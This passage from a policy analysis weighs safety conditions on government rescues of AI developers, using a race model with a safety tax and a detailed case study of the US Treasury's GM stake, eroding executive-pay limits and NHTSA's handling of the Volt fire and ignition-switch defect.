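performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β

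safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how fast results improve as it spends more. The safety tax is θ. When θ is above zero, more capable systems are harder to make safe. "Safety" means the odds against causing a disaster, so a developer with a safety of 9 has odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, of avoiding one.

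A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1. If anyone causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer pays a cost:

expected payoff = (chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × cost of disaster) − spending on computing power

Jensen and colleagues then used a computer to find the point at which no developer could do better by changing only its own spending. They checked their conclusions across many combinations of values but did not prove them mathematically.

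When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α ÷ β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and every developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety. The odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 16% if θ is 1.5, because the extra performance adds more risk than the extra safety work removes. If θ is only 0.5, they rise by about 19%.

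If a subsidy to only one developer is large enough, rivals can barely compete, and the favored developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy often reduces safety, because the developer uses it to race harder. When the safety tax is high, a modest subsidy does less damage if it goes to the more productive developer, because widening the gap between the two reduces the pressure on the leader. In one of the paper's examples with a high safety tax, the safest choice was to subsidize nobody.

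Most rescues would resemble the small subsidy, because they would aim to keep a struggling company in the race rather than give it a large lead. If the company failed because it was less productive than its rivals, the rescue would also narrow the gap between them, which increases the danger when the safety tax is high. A company that failed only because it had borrowed too much might be a better candidate for rescue.

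The effect also depends on the type of rescue. In the model, a developer never runs out of money and its choices depend on the price of computing power, so cheap access to government data centers would change those choices but a one-time cash payment would not. A real company close to bankruptcy can run out of money, and cash could then pay for safety work that it had cut.

Developers cannot enter or leave the race in the model, so it cannot be used to compare a rescue with a bankruptcy. The model also has a fixed prize. If a developer instead earned more from a more capable system even without competition, a huge subsidy would no longer guarantee safety. The model's subsidies are unconditional, but Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheaper computing power in return for committing to a certain level of safety. A rescue with safety conditions is such a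 contract. In a race with a high safety tax, the conditions would keep public money from making the race more dangerous.

### Cheap conditions, costly conditions and cash

Misuse filters are now among the cheapest safety measures a government could require, provided that they are precise. Incident reports cost little to write, and safety training need not reduce performance much. A fixed testing period of a few weeks costs more, but the amount is still modest for a healthy company. In the example above, a six-week delay cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion, or roughly 0.1% of the $1.1 trillion market value that FutureSearch expected. A similar company a tenth of the size would lose about $150 million. The government with a 40% stake would waive the condition once the delay cost this smaller company $12.5 billion, but for the cost to get that high, the company would have to permanently lose about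 a ninth of its business.

An open-ended ban on a company's only competitive model could do that. So could filters that make the model useless to its largest group of customers.

Safety conditions are riskier for a company that is short of cash. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so $1.5 billion was about 1% of that total. A rescued company might have $2 billion left and be losing $150 million a week until its next model goes on sale in eight weeks and ends the losses. If the model is on time, the company still has $800 million at launch. If a safety test delays the launch by six weeks, the company needs $2.1 billion to reach it and runs out of money in the fourteenth week.

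The same delay can also cost such a company more. Suppliers worried about being paid may refuse it long contracts, leaving it to buy computing power at higher short-term prices. Lenders will charge more to cover the gap, if they lend at all, and customers who doubt that the company will survive have good reason to switch during the delay. If the rule also bound its rivals, the company would keep some of those customers, but it would still need money to pay its bills.

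A safety condition is therefore most at risk soon after the rescue, when a delay that would barely affect the company's long-term value could still bankrupt it. The government could set aside $900 million at the start, enough to cover six weeks of losses. Without that reserve, officials would have to find more public money during the test or let the company release the model unfinished.

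## What the US Treasury did as General Motors' largest shareholder

From 2009 to 2013, the US Treasury was the largest shareholder in General Motors and enforced conditions on the company, including limits on executive pay. None of these conditions dealt with safety. The case is still the closest record of a government that had both shares to sell and conditions to enforce, because official watchdogs tracked the money and the pay limits each year.

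### $50.2 billion in, $39 billion out

GM ran short of cash in late 2008, when car sales had collapsed and banks had almost stopped lending. President Bush's administration lent it $13.4 billion that December, and President Obama's added $6 billion the following spring. GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009. The Treasury then lent another $30.1 billion to support its restructuring, and in July a new, smaller company took over most of the old one's assets. Including smaller programs for suppliers and warranties, the total came to $50.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014).

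The Treasury exchanged most of these loans for 60.8% of the new company's common shares. It also received $2.1 billion of preferred stock, and GM still owed it $6.7 billion. GM paid off that debt by April 2010, using rescue money it had not spent, and bought back the preferred stock in December. Almost everything else the government recovered would have to come from selling about 912 million common shares. To break even it needed an average of $44.59 for each, by the estimate in the Congressional Oversight Panel's *An Update on TARP Support for the Domestic Automotive Industry* (2011). (The Treasury's own figure was slightly lower, at $43.52.)

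| Sale | Shares sold | Price per share | Money raised | Price then needed on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010, when GM listed on the stock market | 412 million | $33.00 | $13.5 billion | $52.75 |
| December 2012, to GM itself | 200 million | $27.50 | $5.5 billion | About $70 |
| April 2013 | 58 million | About $28 | $1.6 billion | Almost $80 |
| June to December 2013 | 242 million | About $36 on average | $8.6 billion | No shares left |

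As in the earlier example of selling in stages, each sale at a loss raised the price the Treasury needed on its remaining shares to break even. In November 2010 it sold 412 million shares for $11.59 each below its break-even price, a shortfall of about $4.8 billion. That raised the break-even price on the 500 million shares it kept by almost $10, to about $54. Interest, dividends and other payments from GM lowered it to $52.75.

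In the spring of 2013, the Treasury still had $19.1 billion to recover from its 242 million GM shares. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*, from May 2013, calculated that the share price would have to approach $80 for the Treasury to recover that amount, more than twice what the government had received per share in any sale so far.

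The Treasury sold its last GM shares on December 9, 2013. It had recovered $39.0 billion of the $50.2 billion it put into the company, a loss of $11.2 billion, or $10.5 billion after counting interest, dividends and other income. GM's shares reached nearly $42 later that month. Even if the Treasury could have sold all 912 million shares at that price, it would have received about $38.3 billion, more than $2 billion short of the panel's break-even figure.

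### Four principles and three votes

The Obama administration published four principles for owning shares in rescued companies. The government would sell its shares as soon as practicable. It could set conditions at the start to protect taxpayers and promote financial stability and growth. After that it would manage its stake in a "hands-off, commercial manner" and stay out of daily operations. It would vote only on core matters such as the choice of directors and major transactions.

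The Congressional Oversight Panel judged in January 2011 that the Treasury had mostly kept to these principles. The Treasury had voted its GM shares three times: to appoint directors, to split the stock just before the listing, and to amend GM's charter. Treasury staff spoke to GM's managers at least once a month but said that they only listened. They told the panel that they would not have intervened even if a rescued company had adopted a plan that looked foolhardy to an outsider.

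The Treasury still strongly influenced who ran GM. It had appointed 10 of the 12 directors, including Dan Akerson, whom the board later made chief executive. The administration had also fired Rick Wagoner, the old company's chief executive, before the new company existed.

The Treasury's hands-off approach sometimes worked against repayment. GM bought AmeriCredit, which lends to car buyers with poor credit. The purchase threatened to take business from Ally Financial, the main lender to GM's dealers. The Treasury also held a large stake in Ally, but it declined to block the purchase. The panel found that the Treasury deliberately refused to manage its automotive holdings as a single portfolio. A government seeking the highest total return would at least have asked whether the deal would hurt Ally more than it helped GM.

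The same four principles would allow safety conditions at an AI company, as long as the government set them at the start. But officials might see a decision to stop a particular release as interference in daily operations, and the company would have an incentive to encourage that view. A rescue contract could prevent this dispute by stating that enforcing a condition does not count as running the company.

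### GM's tax losses

The Treasury's third vote, on GM's charter, helped protect the company's right to deduct past losses from future taxable profits. A company usually loses this right in bankruptcy, because tax law treats bankruptcy as a change of control. But the Internal Revenue Service, which is part of the Treasury, had ruled that government holdings under TARP generally did not cause such a change. The new GM could therefore carry forward $45 billion in losses and other costs and avoid tax on its profits for up to 20 years.

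The Congressional Research Service notes that these rulings should have raised the value of the Treasury's shares, and that the tax savings do not count as part of the rescue. Even if investors valued a dollar of tax savings at a full dollar, the Treasury's 60.8% stake would have gained only about 61 cents for each dollar of tax the government lost. The reported loss on the shares would have shrunk while the public ended up worse off. A safety waiver could have the same effect, because it would raise the value of the stake without the added public risk being recorded in any account.

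The tax service issued the first of these rulings in October 2008, before GM had received any money, and they covered rescued companies generally, so their original purpose was not to raise GM's share price. The rulings are evidence that a government can help a company it owns in ways that make the rescue look cheaper, but they are weaker evidence that owning shares led it to do so.

### What counted as success

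In July 2009, Ron Bloom, a senior Treasury adviser on the carmakers, told the panel that success meant recovering as much of the invested money as possible. He also mentioned saving jobs and fixing the companies' long-term problems. On the day of GM's listing, Austan Goolsbee, by then the president's chief economist, said in a White House video that the investment "was never really about the stock market" but about jobs.

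The Congressional Oversight Panel complained that these aims conflicted and that the Treasury stressed different ones at different times, so outsiders could not easily judge whether it had succeeded. For example, cutting jobs might be the best way to improve the return, and a quick sale would put GM back in private hands but might lose money. An official with several aims can defend almost any decision, so if safety were only one aim of an AI rescue, an official could justify waiving a safety condition by pointing to jobs or repayment.

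When its aims conflicted, the Treasury tended to put selling its stake first. It acknowledged that GM might have become more valuable if the company had waited another year or 18 months to list. But the price could also have fallen, and officials wanted to show investors that the government meant to sell. They also worried about the old GM's bondholders, who were due to receive 10% of the new company and might have disrupted the pricing if they had received their shares first. The panel accepted that nobody can time the market, but concluded that selling so many shares below break-even had made full repayment much less likely.

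The Treasury's haste was harder to defend at Chrysler Financial, Chrysler's former lending business. In May 2010 the Treasury gave up its interest in the company to Cerberus, the private equity firm that owned it. Seven months later, Chrysler Financial sold for 33% more than the Treasury's price had implied. The panel criticized officials for doing surprisingly little research and for not considering what other buyers might pay, though it did not blame them for failing to predict the later sale price.

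In December 2012, the Treasury sold GM shares for $27.50 each, although it needed $52.75 to break even, and announced that it would sell the rest by early 2014. If officials had cared mainly about breaking even, they would have had a strong reason to wait for a higher price. They may have doubted that the price would ever reach $52.75, but they also had a published commitment to exit the investment as soon as practicable, and they kept it despite the public loss.

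### Feinberg and the $500,000 guideline

The Treasury's handling of executive pay gives more support to the view that repayment weakens conditions. Congress had limited pay at rescued companies from the start, but several still paid billions of dollars in bonuses for 2008. On February 4, 2009, President Obama announced a $500,000 cap on top executives' salaries at the companies that had received the most help. Executives could earn more only in stock, which they could not cash in until the company had repaid taxpayers.

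The law that Congress passed 13 days later restricted bonuses but did not include the $500,000 cap. The Treasury's rules created a Special Master for executive pay and also left out the cap. The Special Master would decide what the 25 highest-paid employees could earn at each of seven companies, including GM, Ally and AIG. Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, took the job that June.

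Feinberg adopted his own guidelines. Total pay should generally not exceed the median for similar jobs at similar companies. Cash salaries should not exceed $500,000 unless there was good cause. Most of the remaining pay should be in stock, which employees could cash in only over several years. They would receive one type of stock in full only after the company repaid the government.

The Treasury's rules also gave Feinberg six principles, which he called inherently inconsistent. One required him to avoid pay that encouraged excessive risk, and another required him to keep the companies competitive so they could keep talented staff and repay the government. *The Special Master's Determinations for Executive Compensation of Companies Receiving Exceptional Assistance* (2012), an audit by SIGTARP, the special inspector general for TARP, found that he "could not effectively rein in excessive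 compensation" because his most important goal was getting the companies to repay.

Feinberg had similarly testified to the oversight panel that Congress, the Treasury secretary and the administration had all made this priority clear. He told the auditors that he faced daily pressure to soften his stance. Companies warned that their best people would leave, and Treasury officials wanted pay high enough to keep the companies on course to repay. He also said no one had overruled him. The audit found that senior Treasury officials intervened in his process only over AIG, whose collapse they feared.

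The priority on repayment seems to have mattered at GM without anyone having to override a decision. An official who already accepts repayment as the main aim will often choose leniency without being told to. The influence of a government stake on safety decisions would therefore be hard to detect, because investigators who looked only for orders from above would find none.

### How the exceptions grew

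Feinberg's guideline allowed cash salaries above $500,000 for good cause. The number of employees who received them at GM rose quickly.

| Year | GM | Ally | AIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2010 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 2011 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Emails from February 2010 show how the test of good cause weakened. Feinberg asked his staff whether they could, or should, let GM pay a few people more than $500,000. They replied that they had offered GM up to five salaries above the limit and four exactly at it, and had let the company decide who would get them. Feinberg was supposed to apply the test to each person, but it had become a quota. SIGTARP found that the office went on to approve nine GM packages above the limit that year. In 2011 the office gave "No Change" as its written reason for four of GM's exceptions.

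Pay for GM's chief executives also rose. Feinberg approved about $5.2 million for Fritz Henderson in 2009, including $950,000 in cash. Henderson's successor, Ed Whitacre, was to receive $9 million a year, including $1.7 million in cash, and Akerson took over on the same terms in September 2010.

Feinberg left that month, and Patricia Geoghegan, a lawyer who had helped him design the process, replaced him. SIGTARP's *Treasury Continues Approving Excessive Pay for Top Executives at Bailed-Out Companies* (2013) examined her decisions for 2012, when only GM, Ally and AIG remained under the limits. She approved all 18 raises the companies requested, worth $6.2 million in total. One was a $100,000 raise for an executive at GM's European unit, which was losing a lot of money. At the three companies, 23 people received cash salaries above $500,000, and about 63% of pay packages exceeded the median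 that was supposed to be the general limit.

Akerson also asked Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner to release GM from the pay restrictions altogether, but Geithner refused. Releasing GM would have required a conspicuous formal waiver, whereas the Special Master's office could grant individual exceptions under a guideline that already allowed them. The office published its decisions, but no single exception ended the limits.

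The third audit, SIGTARP's *Treasury Significantly Loosened Executive Pay Limits Resulting in Excessive Pay* (2014), covered the 2013 pay decisions for GM and Ally. Nine GM employees received raises of 4% to 20%, worth $3 million in total, and most had also received a raise the year before. Twelve pay packages at GM and 18 at Ally exceeded the market median. Together, the two companies had 16 employees with cash salaries above $500,000, about three times as many as in 2009, and the total pay of their top employees had risen 28%.

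By the time Geoghegan set pay for 2013, the Treasury had already lost $8.2 billion on GM. The auditors argued that the only reason to keep the companies competitive was to get taxpayers repaid in full, which was not happening. That is a fair criticism of the official justification, but the Treasury still had a financial interest in GM after full repayment became unlikely. In April 2013 it held about 242 million GM shares, so each extra cent on the share price was worth $2.4 million to it. The Treasury's gain would have matched the full $3 million in raises if they lifted the price by little more than a cent.

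The growing losses also do not easily explain the leniency, because officials were lenient while full repayment still looked possible and stayed lenient when it no longer did. The number of cash salaries above $500,000 at GM rose from two to nine in early 2010, before the Treasury had sold any shares. GM and Ally together had 17 such salaries in 2011 and 16 in 2013. A government that cared only about announcing a profit would have had less reason to stay lenient once a profit no longer looked possible. The Treasury's behavior is broadly consistent with wanting to limit its loss, but also with officials finding it easier to repeat the previous year's decision than to reverse it.

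### The Treasury's defense

Geoghegan (2013), in *Written Testimony Before the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform*, argued that the office had struck the right balance. Starting in 2009, it had cut average cash pay for top executives at the seven companies by more than 90% and their total pay by more than 50%. The government had recovered all $352 billion of its assistance to the seven as a group, plus more than $6 billion, counting Federal Reserve as well as Treasury money. She said the guidelines had never been rigid formulas and that each decision required judgment.

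She also reported that GM's packages for 2012 were on average at the median for similar jobs, while Ally's were well above it. Most of the pay was in stock, as were more than 97% of the raises approved that year. The law also barred executives under the Special Master from receiving cash bonuses, which comparable companies could pay. As a result, average total cash pay at GM, Ally and AIG was 63% below the median for similar positions. GM's other shareholders seemed content with its pay for 2011, which 97% of votes cast approved.

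This defense is a partial answer to the criticism, because the limits still held pay down, especially cash, and a company that pays the median on average will pay some people more than that. But the largest cuts came at the beginning and covered companies with very different pay. Feinberg had told the panel that Citigroup's three best-paid people earned more before he arrived than all 25 of GM's. The average for the seven companies is therefore weak evidence of how strict the office was with GM.

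Using the median also favored the companies. GM would have collapsed without public money, yet the office compared it mostly with companies that had not needed any. SIGTARP found no documents showing that the office had studied what companies in bankruptcy or liquidation paid. A contract could similarly favor an AI company if it required only as much testing as competitors do, because the requirement would fall whenever they tested less.

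Geoghegan agreed with the auditors that the office's main aim in setting pay was to get taxpayers repaid. She quoted Feinberg as saying that the office sought to set pay that would "maximize the likelihood, first and foremost" that taxpayers got their money back. She and the auditors disagreed over whether the office had conceded too much to that aim.

### Private jets and American factories

When GM bought back 200 million shares in December 2012, the Treasury agreed to waive several other restrictions on the company. According to the 2013 edition of the Congressional Research Service report, they included a ban on buying private jets and a requirement to keep manufacturing in the United States at specified levels. The pay limits stayed in place, but certain reporting requirements had ended by the time the Treasury sold its last shares a year later.

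The Treasury therefore let the production requirement end while it still owned about 300 million shares. GM's business was growing at the time. Its North American workforce rose from 96,000 at the end of 2010 to 101,000 two years later, and by late 2013 it had announced $10.1 billion of investment in US facilities since 2009. The requirement may have been little burden on the company by then. However, the workforce figures include Canada and Mexico and do not measure production, so they cannot show whether GM would have met the required levels without the obligation.

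This is the clearest waiver in the GM case, and the Treasury granted it in the same deal that brought in $5.5 billion. GM paid 7.9% more than the market price, a premium of about $400 million. The Congressional Research Service does not describe the premium as payment for the waivers, and GM may have been willing to pay it just to reduce the government's stake. Still, a company is in a good position to negotiate its way out of a condition when it is buying shares the government wants to sell. An AI company with enough cash could offer the government a good price for its shares in exchange for dropping a testing requirement.

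The pay limits probably survived because they did not depend only on an agreement between Treasury and GM. Congress had written the bonus restrictions into law, and a formal Treasury rule kept GM under the Special Master until it left TARP. The $500,000 figure, a guideline with exceptions for good cause, had no such protection and weakened. This suggests that the essential part of a safety condition should be in a law or formal rule, with as little as possible left to guidelines that allow such exceptions.

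### How far the pay limits resemble safety conditions

The pay limits are a fair parallel to safety conditions in one important way. The companies said the limits made them less valuable, and an AI company would say much the same about a long safety test. GM told the auditors that some candidates for chief financial officer had declined to interview because of the pay rules. AIG's chairman complained to shareholders that the restrictions hurt the business and made it harder to repay taxpayers.

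The warnings about pay appear to have been exaggerated. Feinberg recalled hearing that executives would leave and might even go to China, but most stayed. At GM, 20 of the 22 top employees in the office's count were still there the following year. SIGTARP cautioned that the overall retention figure left out people who had quit before the first decisions, and the figure also could not count people who never applied. The companies' threats influenced the pay decisions before anyone could test them. Similarly, officials could waive a safety condition because of a predicted loss of customers and never learn whether the prediction was right.

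In other respects the comparison is weaker. Executives gained personally from looser pay limits, so they had an unusually strong reason to fight them. The main harm from too much pay was unfairness to taxpayers and perhaps some encouragement to take risks, whereas a dangerous AI model could injure people who have nothing to do with the company. Officials might be much more reluctant to give way on safety. (The safety questions that did arise at GM, such as its faulty ignition switches, fell to the road safety regulator and not to the Treasury.)

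Feinberg's use of stock would narrow the first of these differences in an AI rescue. He wanted executives to benefit from the company's long-term success, and he tied some of their stock to repayment. At an AI company, the same pay rules would let executives gain personally from a higher share price and a faster exit, which would give them a reason to oppose any costly safety condition. The government could reduce this pressure by making part of the stock also depend on whether the company meets its safety conditions.

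The aims written into the rules matter too. Feinberg had to consider repayment under the Treasury's own principles. A safety official would be in a stronger position if the rescue contract limited that official to considering the risk to the public and left any claim about the share price to someone else. GM provides no evidence of how well this would work, since the people who set its pay worked inside the department that owned its shares.

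Public attention may also have affected how well the pay limits held. Feinberg told the auditors that political perception "very much" influenced his decisions and that the public had shown relatively little interest in pay at GM and Chrysler. Almost all the anger was directed at AIG and the two large banks. The number of high cash salaries grew faster at GM than at AIG, as one would expect if scrutiny made officials stricter. But public anger did not prevent generous exceptions at AIG, whose chief executive received the largest package of all, $10.5 million a year.

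The Treasury was willing to sell its shares at a loss, giving up a possible higher return to exit sooner. Yet it also made concessions on pay so that the companies could repay it. Both choices are consistent with wanting a quick exit. A stake is easier to sell when the company is healthy and its share price is rising, so a government that wants to exit quickly also has reason to keep the company's managers happy. The desire for a quick exit may therefore have weakened the pay limits at GM as much as the desire for a return did.

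If a government wanted to sell its stake in an AI company quickly, safety conditions would be at particular risk just before a planned share sale. According to the Treasury, those planning GM's listing agreed that missing mid-November 2010 would delay it into the new year, perhaps as late as spring. A safety test that delayed an AI company's new model by six weeks could make the government miss a similar opportunity and remain a shareholder for months longer. Officials might then want to waive the test even if they had already accepted that the sale would lose money.

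Rescued companies can also leave a rescue early to escape its conditions. Citigroup and Bank of America left the strictest part of TARP in December 2009, partly to escape the Special Master, and their executives' pay soon rose. GM could not repay so easily, but Whitacre told the auditors that it would keep none of the Special Master's practices once they were no longer required. An AI company could treat testing requirements the same way, and the better its finances became, the sooner it could repay the government and end them. To prevent this, the government would have to make the safety conditions last for a fixed number of years, whether or not it still owned shares.

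## Whether regulators go easier on companies the state owns

The Treasury limited pay at General Motors, but it had no say over whether the company's cars were safe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency in the Department of Transportation that held no GM shares, regulated their safety. If NHTSA still went easier on GM, then taking safety decisions away from the officials who manage the government's shares would protect an AI company's safety conditions less than supporters of the idea hope.

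Critics accused NHTSA of going easy on GM because the government owned shares in it, both after a battery fire in a Chevrolet Volt in 2011 and over a deadly ignition-switch defect. GM began recalling cars with the defect in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares.

### The Chevrolet Volt fire

The Volt ran on a large battery, with a small gasoline engine to extend its range. On May 12, 2011, NHTSA put one through a routine side-impact test in Wisconsin. The crash damaged the battery, but nobody discharged it, and the wreck went into a storage yard. About three weeks later it caught fire over a weekend and burned the vehicles around it. NHTSA and GM learned of the fire on June 6, but the public didn't learn of it until November 11, from a Bloomberg reporter.

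NHTSA's head, David Strickland, explained the gap to Congress in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Volt Vehicle Fire* (2012). His engineers had to rule out arson and the other cars as causes. They crashed more Volts, but none burned. They then built equipment to damage the batteries directly. On November 24, a battery they had damaged a week earlier caught fire, and NHTSA opened a formal investigation the next day. It closed the case on January 20, 2012, after GM designed a stronger shield for the battery. NHTSA's *Post-Crash EV Fire Hazard* (2012) lists four fires or overheated batteries in the agency's own tests, but no complaints, fires or injuries among the 14,735 cars it covered.

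Representative Jim Jordan, who chaired the hearing, called the government's stake in GM a conflict of interest. He pointed out that Strickland had testified to the same subcommittee about fuel economy in October and had not mentioned the fire. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood had also declared the Volt safe on December 6, when the formal investigation was less than two weeks old. Strickland denied that the stake or the Volt's sales had affected his decisions. He said that nobody in the administration had asked him to hold anything back, and that it would have been irresponsible to announce a danger before the agency had established one. GM's chief executive, Dan Akerson, also denied asking for special treatment and suggested that GM had not received any, citing two months of bad publicity.

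Opening a formal investigation was stricter than NHTSA's usual practice, since the agency rarely does so without reports of real accidents. The five months of silence are harder to judge. One Republican on the subcommittee contrasted them with the government's quick public criticism of Toyota over sudden acceleration, but Toyota drivers had already reported that problem on the road. A fairer comparison would be with how NHTSA handled a fire after testing in a new type of car from a company the government had no stake in. The full committee's chairman, Darrell Issa, asked the subcommittee to check how often NHTSA had taken six months to respond to a known catastrophic event, which would have provided part of that comparison.

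Even if NHTSA kept quiet to protect the Volt, the government's shares may not have been the reason. The administration wanted a million electric vehicles on the road by 2015 and offered buyers a $7,500 tax credit, whichever company made the car. An official who cared about that goal would have had the same motive to protect Nissan's electric Leaf.

### The ignition switch

In the second case, a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key out of the "run" position in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM models. The engine then stopped, and the air bags might not inflate in a crash. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) linked the defect to more than 110 deaths.

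Soon after the recall, Peter Flaherty of the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative watchdog group, asked Congress to examine whether public ownership of GM had influenced the failure to deal with the cars. When journalists asked Attorney General Eric Holder about this, he replied, "I'm not sure that is necessarily true," according to Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response*. Holder would not say more because he had neither confirmed nor denied that an investigation was under way.

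The inspector general's findings make it possible to compare NHTSA's conduct before and after the Treasury received its shares in July 2009.

| When | Information NHTSA had | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | A driver's complaint that touching the keys had shut off the engine three times | Contractors filed it under headlights, among other codes |
| Mid-2007 | A state trooper's report that blamed the switch for air bags failing in a fatal crash | Two employees reviewed it, but neither noted the link |
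| November 2007 | A proposal to investigate, citing 29 crashes and 4 deaths | A panel declined it without recording why |
| February 2010 | The results of another crash investigation | Two employees reviewed them, but neither reported them |
| 2010 | New complaints about air bags | Staff dropped the matter after an analyst found that the complaint rate was falling |
| 2012–2013 | 13 GM field reports that may have involved the switch | Staff reviewed one before the recall |

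The failure began before the rescue. By November 2007, more than a year before GM received its first government loan, NHTSA had the trooper's report and a proposal from its own staff. The agency's head of enforcement had written that the case looked like "one we want to jump on". Employees later explained that the panel had misunderstood when air bags are supposed to inflate. The person assigned to watch for new cases left in 2008, and nobody took over the task.

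NHTSA's refusal in 2007 may also help explain its refusal in 2010. The agency seldom returned to a proposal it had declined, and its staff said they needed more and more incidents to justify trying again. Staff overlooked most of the 13 field reports because GM had started sending documents in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's software could not read, and nobody noticed until after the recall.

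The agency was lax with other manufacturers too. One carmaker left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports. NHTSA employees had asked the company about inconsistencies by early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omissions in October 2014. A maker of recreational vehicles failed to file required reports for about ten years, although NHTSA had discovered the problem in 2004. The agency had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records, and the head of its defects office said it relied on an "honor system".

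Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee reached similar conclusions in *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014). They said NHTSA had "ample information" to identify a possible defect by 2007, and they blamed poor technical knowledge, poor information sharing, weak accountability and a tendency to get distracted. They did not list public ownership as a cause. That omission is somewhat informative, because the rescue was one of President Obama's best-known policies and his opponents had every reason to blame it if they had found evidence.

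One figure does fit the suspicion that regulators were later lenient with GM. At the start of 2013, NHTSA began requiring staff to annotate their reviews of complaints. From then until the recall, it received 926 complaints about the affected cars. The employee who did the initial screening passed on only 27 of them, or 3%, for closer study. The usual share for all vehicles was about 10%, which would have been about 93 complaints. The Treasury still owned GM shares for most of that period.

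But this employee handled roughly 330 complaints a day in 2014, spent only seconds on each, and gave engine problems a low priority regardless of who made the car. Complaints about a stalling engine would therefore have received little attention even if the government had never owned part of GM. Separating the two explanations would require comparing similar complaints about GM, Ford and Toyota before, during and after the government's ownership. If the proportion of complaints passed on fell only for GM, and only while the Treasury held GM stock, ownership would be the likely cause.

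GM also bears much of the blame. Its engineers had considered repairs in 2005, but the company decided that none made business sense. One repair would have cost 57 cents a car, according to a document quoted in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2015). NHTSA later said that GM had hidden some of the information the agency needed. But the agency also admitted that it had not understood the technology and had not been skeptical enough, according to Michigan Public's *Safety agency admits flaws, starts reforms after GM case* (2015). Until then, it had mostly not challenged the information carmakers gave it.

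An AI regulator could easily have the same weakness. If it relied on developers to explain their own models, it might miss a danger at a rescued company even if it had no wish to protect the government's shares. An investigator who saw only that the government owned part of the company could then mistake the regulator's lack of knowledge for favoritism.

### Fuel-economy rules for a company the government owned

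While rescuing GM, the government also tightened the fuel-economy rules the company had to meet. On May 19, 2009, less than two weeks before GM's bankruptcy, President Obama announced standards that would rise to an average of 35.5 miles per gallon for 2016 models. Regulators completed the rule in April 2010, when the Treasury owned 60.8% of GM's common shares. On July 29, 2011, when the Treasury still held more than half of its original shares, Obama announced a further increase, to 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025.

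Regulators estimated that the first set of standards would add about $950 to the cost of an average 2016 vehicle, although drivers would save more than that on fuel. GM was selling about 2.5 million vehicles a year in the United States, so absorbing the whole increase would have cost it roughly $2.4 billion a year. The Treasury's share of that, based on its original stake, would have been about $1.4 billion.

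GM did not have to absorb the full cost of meeting the standards, because its competitors faced the same ones and could not easily undercut it. The carmakers also wanted one national standard instead of a separate one for California, and most supported both agreements. A government shareholder can more easily accept a rule that covers the whole industry than one that applies only to its own company, so the agreements are weak evidence of whether the government would have imposed the standards on GM alone.

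The terms of the 2011 agreement also helped GM by setting easier targets in the early years for pickup trucks, which earned Detroit's carmakers much of their profit. Volkswagen refused to support the agreement and complained that it favored large trucks over cars. But the same terms helped Ford, which had taken no rescue money, and Chrysler, in which the Treasury had just sold its last shares. The American carmakers' political influence would explain the easier targets just as well as the government's stake in GM would.

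Jordan suspected that NHTSA had kept the Volt fire quiet to protect the talks on the new fuel-economy standards, which were under way that summer. Strickland replied that the law barred his agency from counting electric cars when it set its standards. This did not fully answer the suspicion, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which wrote the matching limits on greenhouse gases, faced no such restriction.

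### Public and private plants under the same laws

Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* compared thousands of public and private facilities subject to the same US environmental laws, because a single company's record cannot show how a regulator would have treated it under different owners.

The researchers studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act, which limits air pollution, from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. The researchers also studied 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Each utility served at least 10,000 people, and governments owned about 89% of them. The researchers adjusted for differences such as facility type, past violations, and local poverty and unemployment. They compared penalties only among facilities that had broken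 the rules.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any Clean Air Act violation in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| A high-priority Clean Air Act violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking-water testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| A sanction for violating the Clean Air Act | 1% less likely | No |
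| A fine for violating the Clean Air Act | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for violating the drinking-water law | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals violated the Clean Air Act in a typical year, so a 9% increase means roughly one more violator for every hundred facilities. The evidence of leniency comes mostly from fines. Regulators took some action against public polluters almost as often as against private ones, but they were less willing to fine the public ones.

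Konisky and Teodoro argue that even the differences that are not statistically significant are informative, because their data cover nearly every facility under these laws. When they included every type of large air polluter, public facilities still seemed to commit more violations, but the difference was no longer significant. They suggest that this broader group was too varied to compare well.

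They attribute the pattern to the incentives on each side. A public manager who needs new equipment must persuade politicians to raise taxes or prices, whereas a private company can often pass the cost to its customers. A fine on a public agency takes money from the public that the regulator is meant to protect. The regulator can hardly threaten to close a city's only water supply, and public agencies often have political allies who can get a penalty reversed. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over the Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

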